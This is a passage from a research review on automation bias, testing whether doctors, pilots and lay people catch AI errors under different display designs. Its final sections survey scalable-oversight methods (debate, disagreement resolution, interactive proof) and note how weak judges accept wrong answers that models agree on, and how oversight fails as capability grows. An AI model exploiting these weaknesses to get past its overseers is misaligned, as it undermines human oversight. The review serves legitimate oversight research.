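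Evidence on request would not have helped anyone with the misleading house, because participants could already look at the evidence for all three prices. Quotations, links and a second check of the figures would only have confirmed that the six features were accurate. To get the price right, people needed information about the house that the system didn't have. A biopsy can provide that kind of additional information about a skin lesion.

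## Do the findings hold for professionals in high-stakes work?

The four direct comparisons of recommendations with evidence-only displays mostly tested lay people who were not rushed. Doctors and pilots know more about the decisions they make, often have to make them faster, and may have to defend them afterwards. Their knowledge should help them catch a system's errors, but pressure may stop them from using it. The studies of ear disease and respiratory failure tested clinicians, but neither included a group that saw only evidence.

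### Doctors who followed wrong advice

Research on how doctors respond to wrong advice predates the current language models. Gaube, Suresh and colleagues (2021), in *Do as AI say*, gave 265 physicians eight chest X-rays, each with a suggested diagnosis; six suggestions were correct and two were wrong. The group included 138 radiologists, and the rest worked in internal or emergency medicine, where doctors often look at X-rays but have less training in reading them. Human experts wrote all the suggestions, but some participants believed they came from an AI.

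Both groups were far less accurate when the advice was wrong, whoever they thought had given it. Radiologists rated the advice as worse when it carried an AI label, but the label made no significant difference to their diagnoses.

| | Radiologists | Internal and emergency medicine |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong both times the advice was wrong | 28% | 42% |
| Right both times the advice was wrong | 28% | 17% |

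Expertise helped, but more than a quarter of the specialists caught neither error. Nobody read the X-rays without advice, so we don't know how many of these diagnoses the physicians would have missed on their own.

The doctors in that experiment never found out whether they had been right. *Doctors vs. Algorithms* (Vinas, Blanco and Matute, 2026) tested whether doctors would stop believing an AI once the results contradicted it. The doctors treated 60 imaginary patients who had a made-up disease. An AI had labelled half the patients as highly sensitive to a new drug and half as less sensitive. For each patient, the doctor decided whether to give the drug and then immediately saw whether the patient recovered. The labels were meaningless, because both groups responded in the same way.

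The drug worked in the first experiment, which had 105 physicians, and had no effect in the second, which had 118. At the end, the physicians rated the drug's effectiveness for each kind of patient from 0 to 100.

| | Drug works | Drug does nothing |
|---|---|---|
| Recovery with the drug | 70% | 70% |
| Recovery without the drug | 20% | 70% |
| "Highly sensitive" patients treated | 89% | 78% |
| "Less sensitive" patients treated | 56% | 37% |
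| Rated effectiveness, "highly sensitive" | 69.5 | 67.6 |
| Rated effectiveness, "less sensitive" | 51.0 | 47.2 |
| Correct rating for both | 50 | 0 |

Following the labels made them harder to disprove. In the first experiment, the average physician left only about 3 of the 30 "highly sensitive" patients untreated, too few to learn how such patients do without the drug. But a lack of untreated patients can't explain the ratings in the second experiment. There, the average physician left about 19 "less sensitive" patients untreated and would have seen about 13 of them recover, compared with about 8 of the 11 who got the drug. The physicians still gave the drug a rating of 47 for these patients.

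Some of that overestimate might have happened without an AI, because people often credit a treatment when most patients get better anyway. No group worked without labels, so the study can't separate this tendency from the AI's effect. But the gap of about 20 points between the two kinds of patient can only come from the labels. Vinas and colleagues also accept that deferring to the AI may have been reasonable, since the doctors knew nothing else about the disease and many are trained to follow established classifications.

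The result counts against the expectation that people will use evidence to correct a verdict that stays on the screen. The physicians had all the evidence they needed, but they saw it one patient at a time and had to keep count in their heads. A display that tallied recoveries with and without the drug would have made the mistake much easier to see. The experiment doesn't show whether that would have been enough, or whether the designers would also have had to remove the labels.

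### Two minutes to decide

In *To Recommend or Not to Recommend*, Mastrianni, Kim and colleagues (2025) tested clinicians under time pressure. Their 35 participants were surgeons, emergency and critical care doctors, and one nurse practitioner. In each of 12 simulated cases, they had to decide whether a badly injured child needed a blood transfusion or brain surgery. A voice read out the findings for about a minute and a half, then a countdown clock gave the participant another 30 seconds to finish.

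Participants had no AI in three of the cases. In another three, a screen collected the findings as the voice reported them. In the other six, participants saw the same screen, which added the estimated risks and a recommendation for each treatment once the voice had finished. A quarter of the recommendations were wrong. The screen without recommendations is an evidence-only display, but it is less like Miller's design than the house and ship displays are, because it didn't sort the findings into those for and against each option.

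Showing recommendations with the findings raised the odds of a correct decision by 80% compared with no AI, a statistically significant gain. Showing the findings alone raised the odds by 26%, but that gain and the difference between the two AI displays could both be due to chance. Neither display slowed people down.

The timing of the answers makes this weaker evidence for recommendations than it appears. Doctors gave most of their final answers while the voice was still speaking, when the two AI screens looked the same. Those early answers were right 64% of the time in the cases that would later show a recommendation and 55% in the others. Some doctors corrected an early mistake after seeing a recommendation, which removed the mistake from the early answers and may explain part of the gap. But there were few such corrections, so some of the apparent benefit of recommendations probably has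 another cause, such as chance.

The timing also shows that a simple count of over-reliance can be misleading. In 71 decisions, participants saw a wrong recommendation before finishing, and in 34 of these they ended with the same wrong answer, which is 48% over-reliance by the usual definition. But in 26 of the 34, they had chosen that answer before the recommendation appeared, and they switched from a right answer to a wrong one in only 2. Showing the recommendation late worked as a form of cognitive forcing, without anyone having to ask the doctors to answer first.

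An earlier recommendation might do more harm. Mastrianni and colleagues describe two experiments with non-experts in which time pressure seemed to make people stick with whichever answer came first. People with less time moved away from the AI's mistakes less when its prediction came first, and were less willing to accept its recommendation when they had already given their own answer. An emergency team can't easily choose the better order, because patient information keeps arriving and someone may need to act before the system has enough of it.

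### Diverting a flight

Pilots face a similar problem when they can't reach their destination and have to pick another airport. *Beyond Recommendations* (Zhang, Feger and colleagues, 2024) tested 32 professional pilots in a flight simulator, using four versions of a tablet tool. All four listed the surrounding airports with their weather, runways and distance, and the fuel that would be left on arrival.

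The plain version did nothing else. The second ranked the airports when an emergency began and recommended up to three. The third, which the researchers call continuous support, marked possible problems at nearby airports, such as a wet runway, in yellow or red during normal flight. If an emergency occurred, it adjusted the marks to the type of emergency, but it never recommended an airport. It was meant to help pilots keep a backup plan in mind, as they already do. The fourth gave continuous support in normal flight and recommendations in an emergency. Eight pilots used each version.

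The most informative of the three scenarios was a flight to Hamburg, whose airport closed because of a power cut. The tool recommended Hanover, the usual alternative, without taking traffic into account. Hanover was filling up because every other flight to Hamburg also needed somewhere to land. Pilots learned this if they asked about traffic, but those who chose Hanover had not considered traffic.

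| Version | Pilots who chose Hanover |
|---|---|
| No AI | 1 of 8 |
| Recommendations | 6 of 8 |
| Continuous support | 4 of 8 |
| Continuous support, then recommendations | 3 of 8 |

Only the group with recommendations alone did significantly worse than the group without AI. This fits the claim that a wrong verdict makes people miss answers they would otherwise have reached, even when they are experts doing their own job. The result is much weaker evidence that continuous support is safer than recommendations, because a difference between six pilots and four could easily be chance. The group without AI may also have been a little lucky, since only five of the seven who avoided Hanover mentioned traffic.

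Continuous support misled pilots in a different way. It marked the runway at Berlin, a good alternative, in red because the runway was slightly wet. The runway report was accurate, but the colour exaggerated its importance. Pilots without AI saw the same report and dismissed it as unimportant. Pilots with the red marks also thought the runway was fine, but many found the colour hard to ignore, and one said it had made him look at Hanover.

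Recommendations alone didn't save time over continuous support either, because pilots had to stop and check them. In another scenario, a passenger had a heart attack over the sea. Pilots with both kinds of help decided about 80 seconds sooner than those with recommendations alone, although the difference was only marginally significant. Six of the eight had used the recommendation to confirm a plan of their own. A later paper, *Augmenting Human Cognition With Generative AI* (2025), draws on this study to argue that a system can still make recommendations if it also helps users reason towards an answer.

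Cockpit training offers a precedent for withholding a recommendation. One pilot explained that a captain shouldn't announce a preferred airport and then ask whether the first officer agrees, because the first officer will probably say yes. The captain keeps the question open so that the first officer can catch a mistake. But the pilots disagreed about whether software should do the same. Of the 32 pilots, 17 found recommendations helpful or wanted them added, and 11 rejected them or found them unhelpful. Thirty said the tool's main benefit was having all the information in one place, which even the version without AI provided.

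### Heavy caseloads and rare errors

Miller doesn't recommend evaluative AI for organisations that make decisions at scale, and the extra time it takes is a good reason not to. In Benk and Miller's word puzzles, people who explored evidence without a verdict took about 20 seconds longer per puzzle than people who saw only a verdict. If assessing a photograph of a skin lesion also took 20 seconds longer, a clinic that screens 300 photographs a day would need another hour and 40 minutes each day.

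*Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026) reviews the evidence on AI and doctors' diagnoses. AI has done well in large screening programmes. In a Swedish trial with almost 106,000 women, AI support raised the number of breast cancers that radiologists found from 5.0 to 6.4 per 1,000 women and cut their reading workload by 44%. In a colonoscopy trial, software that flags possible growths in real time raised the share of patients in whom doctors found a precancerous growth from 40% to 55%. By contrast, access to GPT-4 barely changed doctors' scores on open-ended diagnosis. They scored 76% with it and 74% without it, while the model alone scored 92%.

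This contrast might be due to how much work checking takes. A doctor can look at a marked spot in seconds, but may have to work through the whole case again to check the diagnosis of a complicated illness. To test this, researchers would have to vary the work of checking while keeping the task the same. The contrast is also less sharp than Sánchez suggests. The review found only one randomised trial of open-ended diagnosis, but Everett and colleagues ran another, in which doctors scored clearly higher with a version of GPT-4 than without it.

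A system can also save work without giving a verdict. Zhang and colleagues describe a tool that directs pathologists to the parts of a tissue image that may contain a tumour, without showing how confident the model is, or even whether it classified them as tumour. Its designers set it to flag too much rather than too little, so a pathologist who finds no cancer in the flagged areas can be fairly sure there is none elsewhere.

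Rare errors are harder to study because an experiment has to include enough errors to analyze. Mastrianni and colleagues therefore made a quarter of the recommendations in their study wrong, far more than a hospital would accept.

Experiments in which the AI system is often wrong may overstate the share of errors that professionals would catch when it is rarely wrong. Suppose a doctor objects to half of a system's wrong verdicts and a tenth of its right ones. If the system is wrong half the time, 100 cases will produce 25 justified objections and 5 mistaken ones. If it is wrong once in 100 cases, 1,000 cases will produce 5 justified objections and 99 mistaken ones. A doctor who learns that most of their objections are mistaken will object less often and then catch fewer errors.

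When the verdict is hidden, people also lose more right answers as the system's errors become rarer. If the estimated rates from the house-price experiment held elsewhere, hiding the verdict would lower overall accuracy once the system was right more than about 76% of the time. At 99%, people would catch about two more errors in every 1,000 cases but lose about 65 right answers. Doctors may catch more errors and lose fewer right answers than lay people, but nobody has measured this with a highly accurate system.

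Long-term use of AI could also weaken doctors' own skills. One before-and-after study in Sánchez's review looked at colonoscopies done without AI. Doctors found a precancerous growth in 28.4% of them before AI became routine and in 22.4% afterward. A before-and-after comparison can't rule out other causes. If doctors did lose skill, they would catch fewer errors with any design of the AI system, and the drop would probably be largest with designs that leave them to find the answer themselves.

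### Nine infants in Norway

In a much smaller study, *What Does Explainable AI Mean in Practice?*, Sporsem, Finserås and colleagues (2026) followed one system into a clinic. They spent 18 months with a team in Trondheim that was building software to predict cerebral palsy, a movement disorder that begins in early life. The model was trained on 557 videos of infants and calculates a risk between 0 and 1 from a three-minute video of a baby. Specialists usually can't make a confident diagnosis until a child is one or two years old, and one described the assessment as partly a gut feeling.

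The team first used standard techniques to explain how the model worked, but the explanations did not satisfy the clinicians. Three clinicians then tried the software on nine infants and met with the developers after each one. They came to trust it when they could examine its predictions in detail and compare them with their own assessments, which a simple graph of the prediction allowed them to do. Sporsem and colleagues use the term "evaluative requirements" for what a system must offer so that users can scrutinise its output against their own judgement. They recommend finding these requirements by building prototypes and watching people use them.

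The name comes from Miller's evaluative AI, but the design differs because the clinicians saw the system's risk score, which is a verdict. The study therefore supports giving people a way to examine a verdict more than it supports hiding one. The hospital let the team show the prediction only after the clinicians had decided on the infant's treatment. This protected the infants and ensured that the clinicians always had their own answer first, but it means the study can't show whether the system would have changed a decision for better or worse. Only about one in ten infants in the screening programme has cerebral palsy, so a group of nine would be expected to include about one. The study is useful evidence about what clinicians want, but it provides almost no evidence about whether they would catch a wrong prediction.

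### Does a vignette predict practice?

Most medical results so far come from vignettes, short written or simulated cases with a known answer. Sivaraman, Morrison and colleagues (2025), in *Over-Relying on Reliance*, argue that such experiments, including some of their own earlier work, often measure the wrong thing.

Researchers usually record whether a doctor accepts or rejects the AI's answer, but a doctor may accept one part of a recommendation and ignore another. The AI's role may also be unrealistic. In a study, its answer appears at a fixed point and the doctor has to consider it, whereas in a hospital it might arrive after the doctor has already ordered the treatment. The AI's task is also often only a small part of the doctor's job. A wrong diagnosis that misleads a doctor in a vignette might in real life lead them to order a test that could reveal the mistake. Doctors may also use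 an AI for purposes unrelated to accuracy, such as explaining a decision to a patient.

The point about tests is strong. In a vignette about a skin lesion, a doctor who wrongly accepts "basal cell carcinoma" has failed. In a clinic, the same doctor might send a sample to the laboratory and learn that the lesion is melanoma. But follow-up doesn't catch every error. If the system wrongly calls the lesion a harmless keratosis and the doctor accepts that, there may be no biopsy. In the trauma study, a child who needs blood can't wait for the next test.

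Sivaraman and colleagues would keep measures of reliance, but they want researchers to decide which behaviour matters and then build the most realistic test of it they can. For example, a radiologist could write a free-text report, as they would for a real patient, instead of accepting or rejecting a label. Researchers could also measure the outcome of the doctor's whole task instead of just the part the AI performs, and let clinicians explore working systems early enough to change them.

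Researchers in the Swedish breast-screening trial counted the cancers that appeared between screening rounds to see whether radiologists with AI were missing more of them. There were 1.55 per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without, so they were not. However, this result doesn't show what radiologists did when the AI was wrong. To calculate a catch rate, researchers have to know which outputs were errors, and in ordinary practice they often find out months later or never. A simulator is a reasonable compromise. Four pilots whom Zhang and colleagues consulted beforehand about the heart-attack scenario said they would divert to Portugal or turn back to Tenerife rather than land in Casablanca. In the simulator, 31 of the 32 pilots chose Casablanca.

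### A list or a directive

Some of the trauma doctors worried that overruling an AI could lead to legal trouble or make their colleagues distrust them. One surgical resident said junior doctors might be more afraid to go against the system. With an evidence-only display, there is no recorded verdict to overrule, which might make it easier for doctors to act on a doubt. None of these experiments varied legal responsibility, so its effect on the catch rate is unknown.

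In the United States, the difference between a recommendation and a directive affects whether software counts as a medical device. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates medical devices, but a 2016 law exempts some software that supports doctors' decisions. The FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), which is non-binding guidance, explains how the agency interprets this law. The FDA revised the guidance on January 6, 2026 and replaced it with another version on January 29.

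Software is exempt only if it meets four criteria. It must not analyse medical images or signals such as a heart trace. It must work with medical information, such as symptoms or published guidelines. It must support a professional's decision or recommend options, without replacing or directing their judgement. And it must let the professional independently review the basis for each recommendation, so that they don't rely mainly on the recommendation.

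Under the first criterion, the skin-lesion tools are devices whether they output "melanoma" or only list evidence for and against it, because they analyse photographs of moles and the FDA counts dermatology pictures as medical images. The choice between these designs matters to whether software that works from a patient's symptoms, history and test results counts as a device.

The FDA used to insist that such software give a list of options. Critics said this forced developers to invent alternatives when medical guidelines pointed to only one treatment, according to the law firm Frier Levitt. Under the 2026 guidance, a single specific output still fails the third criterion. But if only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other criteria, the FDA does not intend to enforce the device rules. For example, a program could suggest one diagnosis when the alternatives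 are highly improbable, as long as a professional reviews and finalises it.

The weak point is that someone has to decide whether only one option is appropriate, and the software may get this wrong. If a program wrongly treats a melanoma as a case with only one plausible diagnosis, it will leave out the alternative the doctor needs. But the old rule offered less protection than it seems to, because a list with the most likely diagnosis at the top still gives a verdict.

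The agency's revision also removed automation bias and time pressure from the test of whether software merely supports a decision, according to JD Supra's *“Deregulation” on the Menu*. The National Law Review's *Ringing in the New Year with Digital Health* (2026) reports that the level of automation and time-critical use now count under the fourth criterion, which is whether a professional can review the basis for a recommendation. That is sensible, since a doctor with 30 seconds to decide can't review much. But doctors who can review the basis may still review it badly. In Chanda and colleagues' study, doctors often gave up a right answer when a citation seemed to support the AI's wrong one.

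### Awareness of bias in the EU

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires human oversight of high-risk AI systems, which cover areas such as education, asylum and criminal proceedings as well as some regulated products. The company that provides a system must enable the people who oversee it to "remain aware" of the tendency to rely too much on its output, which the Act calls automation bias. Laux and Ruschemeier (2025), in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, believe this is the first EU law to name a cognitive bias.

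They also think the duty is in the wrong place. The provider controls the design of the screen, but the hospital or agency that uses the system controls the workload, the training and the time allowed for each case, all of which can affect automation bias. The Act requires these organisations to assign competent people to oversight, but Article 14 puts the duty to enable awareness only on the provider. Enforcement would also be difficult, because proving that an overseer relied too much on a system usually requires knowing the right decision, which nobody knows in many cases.

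Awareness of automation bias may not help much. Sánchez's review includes a trial in which physicians trained in AI literacy still followed a model's wrong advice. Article 14 of the EU AI Act doesn't require providers to hide or delay a verdict, although the experiments suggest that doing so can affect people's reliance. Laux and Ruschemeier propose that the Act's technical standards refer to current research on automation bias, which would at least give providers a reason to consider these design changes.

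Article 14 does not apply yet. Most of the Act's provisions were due to take effect on August 2, 2026, but an amendment that came into force in July postponed the rules for high-risk systems. According to Loyens & Loeff's *Extended deadlines for high-risk AI systems*, the rules will now apply to stand-alone systems from December 2, 2027, and to AI built into regulated products as a safety component from August 2, 2028.

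### When a score becomes the decision

Article 22 of an older EU law, the General Data Protection Regulation, gives people the right, with some exceptions, not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly serious effects on them. A company might try to avoid this rule by having an employee approve whatever the computer suggests.

The EU Court of Justice made that harder in December 2023, in a case about SCHUFA, a German credit agency that calculates how likely people are to repay their debts and sells the scores to lenders. A woman who had been refused a loan asked the agency about her score. SCHUFA argued that it only supplied information and that the lender made the decision. The court ruled that producing the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to enter into a contract with the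 person.

Under the ruling, a verdict's legal status depends partly on how people use it. If a lender nearly always follows a score, signing the form does not make the decision a human one. It is hard to show how strongly a lender draws on a score, just as it is hard to measure reliance, because the lender might have refused the loan anyway. The ruling also does not settle how the law would treat a system that gives the lender evidence for and against a loan but no score, even if the lender could work out the verdict from that evidence.

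## Can people still check a system more capable than they are?

Withholding the verdict pays only while the system is wrong often enough. In Le and colleagues' house-price experiment, people who saw evidence for every price had 20.6 points less over-reliance than people who saw a recommendation, and 6.6 points more under-reliance. Treat the 20.6 points as the gain in the catch rate, $G$, and the 6.6 points as the extra right answers lost, $L$. Suppose an uncaught error costs $k$ times as much as needlessly overriding a right answer. The two designs then do equally well when the system's accuracy is

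$$a^{*} = \frac{kG}{kG + L}$$

If both mistakes are equally harmful, this gives 0.206/(0.206 + 0.066), the limit of about 76% mentioned earlier. If an uncaught error is ten times as harmful, as a missed melanoma might be compared with a needless biopsy, the limit rises to about 97%.

Comparing only these two designs leaves out the option of letting the system decide. If the system were right 76% of the time, the same rates imply that people would be right about 69% of the time with either display, which is worse than the system alone.

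| Cost of an uncaught error, relative to a needless override | Evidence beats a recommendation if accuracy is below | Evidence beats the system alone if accuracy is below |
|---|---|---|
| The same | 76% | 66% |
| 10 times | 97% | 95% |
| 100 times | 99.7% | 99.5% |

At 96% accuracy and a tenfold cost, for example, evidence beats a recommendation, but the system alone beats both.

These figures depend on two doubtful assumptions. One is that everyone who departed from a wrong answer chose the right one. With three possible prices, some people may have moved from one wrong price to another, so the assumption favors the evidence design. If only half of the extra departures ended at the right price, the break-even accuracy would fall from 76% to 61%, or from 97% to 94% with the tenfold cost.

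The other assumption is that the rates stay the same as the system improves. These rates come from an experiment in which the model was wrong on half the houses and nobody knew it. A better system will probably make fewer mistakes that its users can recognise, which would reduce $G$. People will also use it for harder questions, where they lose more right answers without the verdict, which would increase $L$. Both changes would lower the break-even accuracy. If the system is right 95% of the time and missing an error is ten times as bad as losing a right answer, withholding the verdict does more harm than good once the gain in the catch rate drops below about 12.6 points.

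How much $G$ falls depends on the capability gap, which is the difference between what a system can do and what its reviewer can do or check without help.

### When checking is cheaper than solving

A reviewer can be much less capable than a system and still catch its mistakes if checking an answer takes far less work than finding it. Raymond Fok and Daniel Weld (2024) argue that AI assistance improves decisions only when it makes the AI's recommendation easier to verify. Zhang and colleagues, whose work on interactive proof supplied the conference-schedule example, adopt this criterion. In *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, Helena Vasconcelos and colleagues (2023) treat checking as a choice about effort, so an explanation can reduce over-reliance if it makes checking easy enough to be worth doing.

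On this view, giving people something they can check matters more than hiding the verdict. People can sometimes check a verdict even without supporting evidence, while a doctor shown evidence for seven diagnoses may be unable to check it, because judging the weights may be no easier than judging a verdict.

Factoring a large number is an extreme case. Finding the two primes whose product is a number hundreds of digits long can be impractical even for the fastest computers, but anyone who has the primes can multiply them and see whether the result matches. On a small scale, factoring 8,051 takes some work, but confirming that 83 times 97 is 8,051 takes very little. The check works equally well whether a person or a machine found the factors.

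Other checks are only as reliable as the people who do them. Suppose a reviewer marks an AI's physics calculation by comparing its final answer with an expert's own solution. If the expert made a mistake and the AI did not, the reviewer would reject a correct answer and record it as an error caught.

Diagnosing a skin lesion falls somewhere between these cases. No short calculation can show whether the lesion is a melanoma, and a doctor may be less accurate than the system at judging it from a photograph. But a biopsy can still settle the question.

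### Research that made people surer of wrong answers

People who can't solve a problem might still be able to check an answer to it if they have time and a search engine. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Confirmation bias* with questions about medicine, contract law, the law of evidence and translation into Lojban, an invented language. Each question had two possible answers. The AI answered 75% of the questions correctly, and participants knew it was usually but not always right.

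In the first experiment, 192 people each answered four questions, asked an older OpenAI model about them and answered again. Their accuracy rose from about 55% to 71%, still significantly below the 75% they would have scored by always accepting the model's initial answer. That answer was wrong on one question per person, and people ended with the right answer in 72 of these 192 cases, a catch rate of 38%, compared with 50% expected from tossing a coin.

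Even some of those 72 catches had little to do with good checking. In 20 cases, the model had given the right answer during the conversation. In 40 others, people noticed a contradiction, pieced the answer together from several replies, or both. Recchia and colleagues warn that looking for contradictions won't work against a model whose errors are consistent with one another, or one that deceives people competently.

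Half of the participants had first read the AI's arguments for both answers. They were significantly more accurate than the others when the AI's initial answer was wrong, and not clearly less accurate otherwise. This is a promising result for showing people evidence on both sides, although the researchers had not planned the comparison in advance. However, the probabilities given by participants who read the arguments fitted the correct answers less well.

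The second experiment gave people much better conditions for checking. Over several weeks, 106 freelancers each researched 48 questions online, spending about 20 minutes on each question. They first read GPT-4's answer and its reasoning. Half also received a list of things to look up, which GPT-4 had generated to help them test its answer.

Doing research made people more confident in the AI's answer even when it was wrong, including in a later group who could earn $15 for each right answer. Recchia and colleagues attribute this to confirmation bias, the tendency to look for and favour information that supports what one already believes. Someone who confirms three true statements in an argument may start to trust its false conclusion. The lists of suggested questions didn't help. People with a list were right 73% of the time, and people without one 74%. Perhaps too few of the questions were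 useful, since experts judged that only about 40% would put a non-expert on a useful track.

Another ten people, who did the research without seeing any AI output, also averaged 73%, but their scores varied much more. Two of them scored 90% and 88%, higher than any of the 106 people who had seen the AI's answers, and another two scored 50% and 58%. Ten people are far too few to show that withholding the answer would help, but the pattern fits the idea that a visible answer pulls everyone's accuracy towards the AI's own, which helps weak researchers and holds back strong ones.

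Hiding the answer might not remove the bias completely. A reviewer who thinks a system is excellent may guess what its answer would be, or assume it must be right. Recchia and colleagues call this an implicit consultancy effect. The effect could be especially strong when the question is whether the system itself is safe, since the reviewer's employer may be hoping for a particular answer.

In an earlier, more encouraging study by Samuel Bowman and colleagues (2022), people who talked to a model did better than the model alone or people without it. Recchia and colleagues reanalysed the data and found that, on factual questions, people were less likely to be right when they exchanged more than one message with the model. They suspect that people gave their own answer when they knew it and otherwise accepted the model's. That is a sensible way to score well, but it depends on people knowing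 things the model doesn't, so it will work less well as models learn more.

### More right answers, fewer corrections

In *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026) studied tasks closer to the supervision of AI, such as spotting deception in a conversation or a dangerous step in an AI agent's plan. They collected 35,613 judgments from 416 people on 3,957 questions. Groups of three people, working without help and deciding by vote, were right on 62.5% of the questions, and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet was right on 65.3%. The people were right and Sonnet was wrong on 12.7% of the questions, so choosing the correct answer whenever either had it would have given an accuracy of 78%.

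The researchers tried two kinds of help. In the first, people saw up to three possible answers from Sonnet, each with a short reason. The answers appeared in random order, without showing the model's confidence, much like Miller's unranked shortlist. In the second, Google's Gemini divided the task into smaller questions, suggested answers to those it was confident about and left the rest to the person.

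| | Model wrong: people's accuracy without help | Model wrong: people's accuracy with help | Model right: change with help |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up to three answers (Sonnet) | 36.7% | 20.6% | +7.3 points |
| Smaller questions (Gemini) | 36.2% | 21.8% | +11.5 points |

The smaller questions raised people's overall accuracy by two points, but people corrected many fewer of the model's errors.

The result for the three answers is evidence against the idea that an unranked list is neutral. When Sonnet's preferred answer to a deception question was wrong but another answer on the list was right, only 11% of the people who picked from the list chose the right one. Picking at random would have found it at least a third of the time. People couldn't see which answer the model preferred, so they weren't just following its ranking. The reason given for the wrong answer may have been more convincing,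 or whatever misled the model may also have misled the people.

Shi and colleagues caution that these comparisons are observational, so the help may not have caused the differences. But the drops were large, at about 15 points, and appeared with two models and two kinds of help.

### Debate

Researchers who study scalable oversight, the supervision of AI systems more capable than their supervisors, try to give people something easier to check than the whole answer. In a debate, two AI systems argue for opposing answers, and a person decides between them. Each system looks for weak points in the other's argument, so the person only has to judge the point in dispute. For example, if one system says a lesion is asymmetric and the other says it only looks that way because of the angle of the photograph, the doctor knows to check whether the angle explains the asymmetry. The method relies on the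 assumption that lies are harder to defend than to expose.

Carro, Mester and colleagues tested this in experiments with 507 people (*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, 2026). Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 debated little-known facts about science and technology. One debate was about whether American policy on supersonic aircraft in the 1970s restricted an existing market or only supported exploratory research. Each person chose between two statements, read one debate and chose again. About half of the participants started with a false belief about the general topic.

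Accuracy rose from 41.3% before the debate to 57.6% afterwards. In a comparison group, where a single AI argued for one answer, it fell from 51.3% to 48.8%. The debate helped people correct false beliefs, but 57.6% is not far above chance. The percentages are consistent with 92 people in the debate group and 80 in the comparison group, which would make the nine-point gap between their final scores only slightly larger than its standard error.

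People had some idea of when to trust their own judgment. Of the judgments they made with at least 85% confidence after a debate, 75% were right, but only about a quarter of all judgments were that confident. Combining several people's votes and giving more weight to the confident ones raised accuracy from 45.8% to 65.3%. Letting people discuss the debate with one another brought no further improvement.

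The results for AI judges were more mixed than the paper's title suggests. GPT-5.2 improved from 84.9% to 90.4%. Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.3% to 79.0%, which could be chance, and Google's small Gemma model fell from 72.3% to 47.5%. Carro and colleagues think many of the AI judges already knew the facts and had little to gain from a debate. They tentatively suggest that debate works best when the judge is weaker than the debaters, but not by too much.

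*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) describes more precisely when a critic is useful. One AI solved a programming or logic problem, a second AI, the critic, agreed or disagreed with the solution, and a weaker AI judged whether it was right. The critic helped in three of five combinations of models. In those three, the critic was better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones, and the judge treated the critic's statements as claims to check. With the critic, the judge accepted 7 to 10 percentage points fewer of the wrong solutions and rejected about as many right ones as it did without the critic.

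In the other two combinations, the critic was no better than the judge, and the judge did less of its own checking once it had the critic's opinion to summarise. Further rounds of argument made no measurable difference in any combination, so a single critique might be enough. The experiment involved no people, but if they respond in the same way, a critic will help a doctor only if the doctor looks at the lesion again rather than just noting that the second AI disagreed.

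### Disagreement resolution

In debate, a judge who is less capable than the debaters has to settle their argument. In disagreement resolution, two AI systems that have reached different answers try to settle their disagreement themselves. In each round, they look for the crux, the specific claim that explains why they disagree, and either may adopt the other's answer. The judge then has to check the agreed answer, or a single crux if they can't agree.

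Jiang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight*, compared disagreement resolution with debate on very hard exam questions where two strong models disagreed and exactly one was right. The judges were weaker AI models, which averaged 19.6% accuracy without help. Their accuracy was 49.2% after debates and 62.1% after disagreement resolution.

That is a clear improvement over debate, but the judges contributed almost nothing to it. The two strong models almost always reached agreement, and one judge, GPT-4o-mini, accepted 605 of the 607 agreed answers, although more than a third were wrong. The judges would have done slightly better, at 64.6%, by always taking the initial answer of whichever model in each pair was more accurate on that set of questions.

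Jiang and colleagues see the judge's small role as an advantage because the method works even with a weak judge. But the small role also means that nobody catches an error both models have agreed on. Jiang and colleagues assume that the models are honest, which is one of the things oversight is supposed to establish. A person might be harder to satisfy than GPT-4o-mini, but a doctor who knows that two systems first disagreed and then agreed has a plausible reason to stop checking.

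### Interactive proof

Under both methods, the AI systems choose the point that the judge examines, whereas in an interactive proof the person chooses it, as with the random checks of a conference schedule.

Suppose an AI multiplies two large grids of numbers, each with 100 rows and 100 columns. Repeating the calculation by the standard method takes a million multiplications. Freivalds' test checks the answer with far fewer. The person makes up a random column of zeros and ones and multiplies the AI's answer by it. Separately, they multiply the second original grid by the same column, then multiply the first grid by the result. If the AI's answer is correct, the two final columns match. The test takes at most about 30,000 multiplications and exposes a wrong answer at least half the time. A wrong answer therefore has at most about a 3% chance of passing five tests, each with a new random column,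 however capable the AI is.

Zhang and colleagues extend this idea to checkers who make mistakes, and show that the work can grow quickly. Suppose a conference schedule has to meet 100 requirements and breaks one of them. The organiser checks requirements at random and does each check correctly 90% of the time. To keep the chance of accepting the bad schedule below 5%, they need more than 300 passed checks, which is more work than going through the whole list twice.

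Smaller checks are worthwhile only if each is easy enough to make up for the extra chances of error. Zhang and colleagues work out when this is true, but they have not measured how reliably people do such checks.

### As the gap grows

In *Scaling Laws for Scalable Oversight*, Joshua Engels and colleagues (2025) studied how oversight changes as the overseen system becomes stronger, using four games: debate, the party game Mafia, a contest over hidden flaws in computer code, and a war game. They measured the gap in strength between the overseer and the overseen system with Elo ratings, which are used in chess to predict who will win. According to Elasky and colleagues, oversight succeeded most often in debate for a given gap, but its success rate fell in all four games as the overseen system became stronger.

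Some of the debate results look more encouraging. More capable judge models did better, and judges did no worse when the debaters were more capable. Recchia and colleagues point out that the questions stayed equally hard throughout, so the stronger judges may have known more of the answers. In practice, people give more capable systems harder problems.

Simulations by Zhang and colleagues suggest how much question difficulty can matter. Claude Sonnet 4.6 answered questions, and a weaker model, Claude Haiku 4.5, challenged its reasoning and decided whether to accept each answer. On graduate-level science questions, Haiku accepted 67% of Sonnet's right initial answers unchanged, and 15% of its wrong ones. On Humanity's Last Exam, a harder test, it accepted 25% of the right ones and 32% of the wrong ones. Its ability to tell right answers from wrong ones, measured as signal-detection sensitivity,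 fell from about 1.5 to about −0.2, which is no better than chance. Haiku could question Sonnet and read its replies on both tests, so a summary of the procedure would not distinguish the two sets of reviews.

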